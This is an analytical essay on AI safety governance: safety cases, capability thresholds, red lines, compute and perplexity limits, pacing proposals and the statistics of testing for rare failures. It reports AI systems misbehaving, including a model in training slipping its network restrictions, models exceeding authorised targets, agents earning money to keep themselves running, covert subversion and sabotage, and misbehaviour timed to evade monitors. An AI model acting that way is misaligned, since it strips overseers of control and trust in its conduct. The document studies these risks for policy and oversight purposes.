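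Suppose a reviewer asks what would happen if someone stole the chatbot's weights. The safeguards run on the company's computers, so a thief could run the model without them. If every attacker had a stolen copy, the added risk would be 5 in 10,000, which is five times the limit. Only the assumption about access would have failed, since the chatbot's capabilities and the experts' results on the website would be unchanged. But without that assumption, the evidence for the third sub-claim would no longer support the top claim.

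The company can try to repair the argument by adding a sub-claim about theft. Let *θ* be the chance that someone steals the weights, and assume for simplicity that a theft would happen at the start of the year and give every attacker a copy. The expected added risk, per 10,000 a year, is then

0.5 × (1 − *θ*) + 5 × *θ*

and this is at most 1 if *θ* is at most one-ninth, or about 11%. The company now has to find evidence that its security is at least that good. If it can't, it has to improve its security or make the chatbot less helpful to attackers before it can repair the case.

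A reviewer who sees only a test score and a pass mark could easily miss this problem. In the written argument, the company has to state its assumption that attackers have no other access, and the reviewer can ask why it believes that. This works only if the reviewer thinks of theft or the company was honest enough to write the assumption down.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has proposed using this kind of argument well before a model's release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it said developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north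 star". It doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has studied before.

The proposal covers only this stage of training, not internal use or public release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Developers would have to show how they discourage bad behaviour during training, contain the model, and monitor it.

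The proposal requires a colleague to write a dissent that sets out any flaws in the safety case and gives a separate assessment of the risk, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

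On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration mistake to get past its network restrictions and gain limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Any argument that the model was harmless because it couldn't reach the outside world would then have failed, whatever was known about the model itself.

The dissent and the vetoes address the main weakness in the Nimrod case, whose writers set out to confirm what they already believed. They are better than asking one team to criticise its own work. But the dissenter and the senior leaders all work for a company that wants to finish the run, and they may miss the same problems. The leader in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in performance reviews, which gives that person a reason to take the case seriously, and perhaps also to play down problems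 that emerge later.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that full adoption of the guidelines would leave developers "miles ahead" of where they were. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that they aren't all held at one level of management. He worried about "the enumeration pattern", presumably meaning the habit of listing dangers and answering them one at a time, which misses any danger that nobody listed. He thinks that even a developer that followed all the guidelines would not have a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is a serious objection, because it is much easier for a developer to show that it has dealt with each item on a list than to show that the list is complete.

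### A new review at each stage

By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. At each stage, from research to internal use to release, reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

The argument has to change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI can't yet fully rely on the model's good behaviour, so it depends heavily on isolating the model, which is an argument from safeguards. Once employees start using the model, they can give it access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and internal systems, as IT之家 explains. Isolation is then much less effective, and OpenAI has to depend more on the model's own behaviour, along with monitoring and other protections. A model that was safe to train behind several barriers may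 be unsafe to connect to a company's systems, even if it hasn't changed.

A safety case can also account for things that a capability threshold does not, such as how many people have access to a model and how it tends to behave. A safety case written for ten researchers has to be rewritten before millions of customers get access, while a threshold for biological or cyber capability stays the same. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. A model can get worse in both ways without becoming more capable, so a developer that looked only at capability thresholds would have had no reason to shelve the model.

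### Outside reviews

Anthropic has published documents that are close to safety cases for one danger, sabotage by the model itself. Its pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall level of risk, though it doubted some of the reasoning and evidence. A reviewer would find it hard to express this mix of agreement and doubt if the developer had published only a pass or a fail.

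OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its evidence from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. OpenAI describes this work as "complementing our safety cases".

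Apollo's assignment is organised much like a safety case. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could covertly work against the company. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: training did not reward models for subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and overseers could detect the reasoning behind it.

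The claim about detection matters most, because the evidence for the claim about internal use depends on it. If a model attempts subversion five times and overseers have an independent 50% chance of noticing each attempt, they will miss all five about 3% of the time. If the chance is 10%, they will miss all five about 59% of the time. A clean record during internal use is therefore very weak evidence unless detection works well.

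Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it was unable to assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which may include the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

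Under these conditions, readers see only part of the evidence. They will learn whether a credible outsider accepts the argument but may be unable to check why. Some secrecy is unavoidable for biological and cyber risks, because a detailed account of how safeguards fail would also help attackers.

### Combining thresholds with safety cases

Safety cases take a lot of work. Anthropic expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, with detailed quantitative assessments and experimental designs. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's planned successor less than a month after releasing Astra. At that pace, reviewers might have a few weeks to examine a case that long, and a developer would be tempted to copy most of it from the previous model's case, which would carry old assumptions over to a more capable system.

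Safety cases are also hard to compare. An outsider can compare two developers' scores on the same capability test. But if one developer argues that its model is incapable of a harm and another argues that its safeguards would prevent it, the outsider has to judge two different arguments based on different evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has suggested international standards could help by establishing "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such standards would make it harder for a developer to present a weak test as strong evidence, but two cases that met them could still rely on very different arguments.

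Developers can reduce the work by writing a full case only when a model crosses a threshold, as Google does at its critical levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to "acceptable levels" (quoted in the LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans*).

Besides the threshold, which determines when a developer has to write a case, the developer needs a risk acceptance criterion, which determines what the case has to prove. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria while planning, then analyses the risk, then judges whether it is acceptable. A developer that writes the case first and decides afterwards what counts as acceptable can make almost any case succeed. The chatbot's added risk of 0.5 in 10,000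 a year passed because the limit was 1 in 10,000. Under the Swiss limit of 1 in a billion for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the same risk would be 50,000 times too high, even if every sub-claim in the case were true.

Thresholds can also be useful within a safety case. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting levels at which this should block further progress. The evidence in a safety case depends on the tests being realistic, and with such a limit the developer knows when it can no longer rely on them.

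If a safety case is required only when a model crosses a threshold, nobody has to write one when testers miss the crossing. OpenAI's proposal for training avoids this problem by requiring documentation for every frontier training run, but someone still has to decide which runs are at the frontier. A developer could limit the extra work by requiring a short safety case for every such run and a full one for models that cross or come close to a threshold.

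Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed combining thresholds with safety cases for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a set level of capability, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site InfoCom. At the first level, the criteria would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably overseers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. They did not specify how to enforce the levels.

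## Deciding for all developers at once: red lines, compute thresholds and limits on capability

A company's own thresholds and safety cases apply only to that company's models, but some risks depend on how fast the whole field moves. If AI systems improve faster than researchers learn to monitor them, or find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them, it matters little which developer is ahead. A developer that stops alone delays the danger by no more than its lead, and a less careful company might reach the same capabilities first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

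An agreement would have to get developers to wait together when neither would wait alone. In an invented example, two developers each decide whether to wait a year for better safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if neither waits, 9% if one does and 4% if both do, and each developer would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. A developer that waits alone also loses 3 units of business, but if both wait, each loses only 1, because customers can't switch to a competitor. Each therefore expects to lose 10 units if neither waits, 12 if it waits alone and 5 if both wait. Without an agreement, neither waits, although both would be better off if they did.

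Whether they can keep such an agreement depends on *g*, the extra profit from carrying on while the other waits. A developer that breaks the agreement expects to lose 9 − *g* instead of 5. If *g* is below 4, it has no reason to break the agreement, and the two companies only need a reliable way to see that the other is waiting. If *g* is above 4, someone also has to impose a penalty. OpenAI describes the difficulty of seeing what other developers do in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, where it says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether they follow comparable standards.

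### Red lines

The simplest limit for a whole field is a red line, which rules out a capability, behaviour or use whatever its benefits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing that set five red lines for AI. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. They also said no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its makers and regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

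The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people supported at its launch in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left governments to choose the red lines. A year later, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can help after an incident, but it doesn't commit either country to a limit.

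The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for red lines on loss of control but doesn't set any. It lists abilities that researchers have begun to measure, such as replicating without help, resisting shutdown and improving the software tools around a model. It considers current abilities insufficient for a loss of control, and treats the measurements as evidence about separate components of the danger.

To apply the Beijing line on self-copying, a tester has to know whether it prohibits an act or an ability. If it prohibits only the act, nobody can find a violation until a model has copied itself without permission. If it prohibits the ability, testers can look for it before release by instructing a model to copy itself and seeing how far it gets. The model has to obtain its own weights, find a computer to run them on, install the copy and keep it running when someone tries to shut it down. According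 to the Singapore contributors, some agents have already earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, which would help with finding a computer. The tester also has to specify the model's tools, its budget and how well the test network is defended, because any of these could change the result.

Epidemiology suggests a way to turn this into a number. Let *r* be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone shuts it down. If each copy makes three attempts and 25% succeed, *r* is 0.75, and an outbreak of 100 copies dies out after producing about 300 more. If 40% succeed, *r* is 1.2, and the tenth generation has about 620 copies. A red line at *r* = 1 would separate outbreaks that die out from outbreaks that grow. But *r* depends on how well people defend their computers and how fast they respond, which testers can't fully reproduce in a laboratory. Regulators would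 have to set the line well below 1 to allow for this.

The other half of the same red line, on self-improvement, is easier to satisfy than it seems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in the company's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. People approved and assisted that work, so it doesn't cross the red line. A developer could still claim to comply if AI did nearly all the work and a person who barely understood it approved each step.

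Some dangers also have no obvious point at which to set a red line. The Singapore contributors describe a gradual loss of control in which many AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Every model could pass a replication test while this happened.

### Compute thresholds

Training compute is much easier to measure than *r*, and legislators have already used it to set a threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

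In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. Since January 2026, it has required developers of such models to report critical safety incidents, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Crossing the European or Californian threshold brings closer scrutiny rather than a ban, which is how Koessler and colleagues recommended using compute thresholds.

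A prohibition based on compute would weaken as training became more efficient. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and fall below the European threshold a month or so later. If efficiency improved twice as fast, this would take about one year. Even at the slower rate, legislators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep it at the same level of capability, and it would soon apply to universities and small companies. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

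Users can also get more out of a model by spending more computation after training. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and can check automatically which attempt worked. Reasoning models also do better when they work on a problem for longer. The European and Californian rules count fine-tuning and other training after the first stage, but not the computation that customers use later. Two people with the same model can therefore have very different capabilities, even though its training compute is the same.

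### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI wants shared thresholds that track capability more closely. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would require proof of safeguards at each threshold and set evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They think perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for these thresholds.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives the correct word one half and one eighth in turn, its perplexity is also 4, because the two probabilities multiply to 1/16, the same as two quarters. In general, if *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the probabilities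 that the model gives to the *n* correct tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to this power. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5. They come from base models, before the training that turns them into chatbots or agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. The table converts the scores into perplexities and into the geometric mean probability given to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

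| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | New solutions to open mathematical problems |
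| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% | Further capabilities that he can't predict |

Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy, whereas perplexity has remained informative across generations of models. It also reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations would miss, and it covers progress by both people and AI. He fears that as soon as 2027 AI could make a sudden series of discoveries about how to train base models, as it recently did in mathematics. Developers can also measure perplexity during training, so they could stop before a model reached the limit.

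The record doesn't show that a given perplexity causes a given capability. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. A regulator therefore can't start from a tolerable amount of harm and work back to a perplexity, the way Campos and colleagues tried to work back to test scores. Perplexity also doesn't compare a model with people, which OpenAI's first principle requires. Models have long been better than people at guessing the next token, so the human score wouldn't be a useful limit.

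### Whether developers could compare their scores

Two developers' scores are directly comparable if they test base models on the same text, divided into the same tokens. According to thezvi, Microsoft did this with OpenAI's permission, testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code and reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft already used OpenAI's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Most developers don't use that tokeniser and don't have access to the code.

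The choice of tokens matters because perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models each predict a 1,000-byte passage with negative natural log-probabilities that add up to 200. If the first model's tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. The first model would seem far more advanced, although both predict the passage equally well. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns against comparing scores across vocabularies for this reason. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. In the example, both models would then score about 0.29 bits per byte.

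The problem of which text to use is harder to solve with a formula. A model trained mostly on code will do better on OpenAI's code than an equally capable model trained mostly on scientific papers. Pachocki doesn't consider OpenAI's code a good test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on. Developers would need a varied text that none of them had trained on, and would have to replace it when it leaked.

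Companies would also have a reason to cheat. If a low perplexity stopped a company from continuing, it would want its model to predict the test text badly, whereas on most benchmarks it wants a high score. It could leave similar material out of the first stage of training and add it later, so that the base model looked weaker than the finished product.

Later training is a problem for a perplexity limit even when developers are honest. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. A limit just beyond GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have allowed the whole jump in OpenAI's hacking scores in late 2025.

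A model can have lower perplexity than another and still make more mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct word a probability of 60% nine times out of ten, and 0.1% the tenth time. It picks the correct word nine times out of ten, and its perplexity is about 3.2. A second model always gives the correct word 40% and a wrong word 60%. Its first choice is always wrong, yet its perplexity is 2.5. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. A case this extreme is unlikely in models trained on the same data, but it is a reason not to treat small differences in perplexity between companies' models as differences in ability.

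Finally, no model can predict every token with certainty, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the minimum is 0.65, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed more than half of its avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, it has removed only 13%. Equal drops in perplexity may therefore reflect very different gains in ability, and Pachocki expects small gains to matter more as models approach the minimum.

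Perplexity therefore suits a limit on base models better than one on finished systems. Developers would need a second measure for later training. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, though Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the work behind it as an early attempt. thezvi thinks companies should publish their perplexity scores even if outsiders can't yet compare them, since each company's own trend shows whether it is speeding up. Publishing the scores would help with a limit on how fast capability grows, but not with a maximum that applies to all developers.

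### Why monitorability comes first

OpenAI bases the first threshold on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki's essay suggests another reason. If a model's abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.70 are unpredictable, nobody can write a test for every new danger in advance. Overseers who can reliably follow a model's reasoning and actions may notice a danger they didn't expect. They also need this ability to trust most other evidence of good behaviour.

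Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. This condition is more definite than "sufficient safeguards", but he would still need to specify how often the new method must detect that a model is hiding something.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post gives no number for the first limit and names no one to check compliance. Pachocki's essay sets no first limit or date either. He warns about the range from 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit just above it would be a natural suggestion, but he doesn't propose one. The choice of limit would affect companies unequally. If it were 0.70, a company at 0.76 would reach it long before one at 0.82, and the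 second could catch up while the first waited. The leading company would have a reason to argue for a limit slightly beyond its next model.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei would limit the pace of progress as well as the level of capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His second essay, from 30 November, outlines a law with five principles, the last two of which deal with pace.

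The first of these is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, during which the developer could not use it to advance future frontier models but could use it for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also describes the other principle, under which the government could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power. He gives no values for the thresholds and would let a qualified agency choose them, so they are currently no more definite than OpenAI's.

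The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human involvement. It would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one. Amodei compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The waiting period may be needed soon, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That speedup is close to Anthropic's own threshold for automated research.

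Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, gaining one year would require waiting almost six months after each new model.

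These figures depend on a speculative forecast, and the wait has purposes besides delay. Having sixty days to discover that a model is deceptive could be valuable even if superintelligence arrived only four months later. But this benefit depends on how developers use the time, so the law would have to require particular checks. It would also have to define "much more capable", or a developer could replace one large improvement with several small ones and never have to wait.

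### The case for a halt

Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a waiting period is nowhere near enough. He compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver should stop, because slowing down doesn't help much when they can't see the edge. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days in total. In the US, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

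The most detailed plan for stopping, the "hardwired pause", would restrict which chips are made. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, who belong to the group behind the plan, explain it in a Mint article. Countries would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that only run approved models, such as chips with a model's weights built permanently into the circuits. As these became plentiful, countries would phase out the older chips. People could keep using AI, and researchers could train models openly at a few internationally governed sites.

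The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, because the chip supply chain offers few ways to evade it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Anyone secretly training a model well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince inspectors that the chips were being used for something else. A country that cheated would also risk losing the benefits of later cooperation.

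Efficiency gains are the main threat to this plan, as they are to compute thresholds. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a forbidden training run that took 300,000 chips today would take about 11,000 after three years and only five after ten. A pause would probably slow these gains, since researchers need chips for their experiments, and the professors say their estimate of a decade depends on the pace. They also admit that countries would need a thorough count of existing chips, and that the companies whose models won approval could become monopolists. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw in an approved model, its developer could add filters around it but couldn't retrain it on chips where its weights are permanent.

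A halt to AI development still needs a threshold, unless it stops all training. Clark summarises one proposed American strategy as a verifiable global halt "above specified thresholds". Supporters of such a halt have to solve the same measurement problem as OpenAI and Amodei.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the first reason seems to apply only to a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. If he still wouldn't, his remaining reasons would be AI's benefits and his confidence in safety, and thezvi finds no explanation of that confidence in Amodei's essay.

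### Objections to any common limit

Some critics reject limits for the whole field because they distrust the people who would write them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article, argues that Amodei's rules would hold back Anthropic's competitors and give power to evaluators with financial and personal ties to the company. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and keep others out.

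A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, which partly answers Le Pogam's objection, but a small company that succeeded would eventually come under rules its rivals had helped write. The objection is strongest where an official or evaluator has to use judgement. It is a reason to prefer measurements that a critic of Anthropic or OpenAI could repeat. Critics can't repeat OpenAI's test on its own code, because that code is private.

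Others doubt that competitors will ever agree. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that a slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats this condition as a reason to expect the race to continue. Scientific American reports that Anthropic also wanted a credible way for each developer to show that it had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the same article, doubted that the company's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, which is some evidence against his view, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In the example of the two developers, Anthropic would be waiting alone, putting itself at a disadvantage while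 hardly reducing the risk.

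## Can tests show whether a threshold has been crossed?

A limit on AI systems, whether one company sets it or all developers share it, works only if someone can tell which systems exceed it. A working attack like Astra's proves that a model has a capability. When a test doesn't find a capability, the model may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Suppose that one in 500 ways of prompting a model gets it to complete a dangerous task, and testers try 200 ways at random. They have a 67% chance of finding none that work. Users who try 5,000 ways between them will almost certainly find one, and the first to do so can tell the others. New tools and further training can also bring out abilities that no prompt would have revealed during testing.

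Capability thresholds and safety cases that argue from incapability suffer most from this problem, because a model passes when testers fail to find a capability. Testers can have advantages over ordinary attackers, which narrows the gap while the developer controls the model. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had a "railfree" version of the model and could read its raw reasoning. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards and read its reasoning.

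### Failures too rare to observe

A developer with a limit on estimated risk has to show that something almost never happens. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e* to the power −*np* when *p* is small. Since *e* to the power −3 is about 5%, a model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of getting through all the trials without a failure. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

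*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total. For a rate of 1 in a billion, the number in the American aviation limit, they would need three billion trials without a failure.

In early 2026, Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The company reran 9,000 requests from past internal use of its coding tool with the new model and found no sabotage. By the formula, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,000. At that rate, a model handling a million such requests a day would sabotage more than 300 of them. If the checks catch only half of all sabotage, the upper bound doubles to 1 in 1,500.

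A big improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a very low failure rate. OpenAI announced that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48%. A score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of 3% after 100 runs, or 0.3% after 1,000 runs. Either rate would be a great improvement on 48%, but neither would be low enough for a model that might do serious damage each time it went beyond its target.

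The formula also holds only if real use resembles the test. Suppose the testers never tried a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on one in 100 of those requests. These failures alone would produce an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and no number of clean trials on the other 99% would reveal them.

Defenders of estimated-risk limits can reply that if harm requires both a misbehaving model and a monitor that misses the misbehaviour, testers can check each separately. If the model behaves well in 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. If the monitor catches all 300 planted attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate is also 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 10,000 after 600 trials, whereas testing the model and monitor together would take 30,000. However, the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, and a model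 that misbehaved deliberately would probably do so when it expected the monitor to miss it.

### How much a model helps people

Many thresholds for biological weapons depend on uplift, which testers can measure directly only by watching people work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

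The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model doubled a novice's chance of success. The trial can't show whether the models crossed that threshold, because the interval includes a large reduction in success, no effect, and an increase well above double. The interval for the main outcome alone is even wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. A threefold threshold would have been easier to apply, since both intervals lie below it.

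A larger trial would help, but it would need many more people. Hong and colleagues calculate that theirs had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial might again estimate an uplift of 1.4 times, this time on the main outcome. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, that trial would need roughly 720 people in each group, more than nine times as many as before, for the top of the interval to fall to two.

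The trial also was not designed to measure the worst case. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the mistake. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk, partly because people will get better at using AI and others will build tools on top of it. There were already signs of some benefit, as people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

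No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic tested newer models in 2026 with 33 participants, including biologists with PhD-level training, but assessed only written plans. Participants with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although no plan was judged fully workable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI could outperform even experts on biology tasks done at a computer. A developer could conclude from such tasks that a model gives dangerous help, or from the laboratory trial that nobody has shown this.

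Thresholds stated as uplift are the most affected by this noise, and comparisons between two models' uplift are even less reliable because both estimates are uncertain. Checking a limit on estimated risk also requires estimating how much harm the uplift would cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift.

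Defenders can reply that an imprecise trial is still useful. Experts and forecasters had expected 27% of participants with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers reports that several people lowered their risk estimates as a result. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. This trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal works only when a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, so it offers little protection against a dangerous open-weight model.

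### Tests at their ceiling

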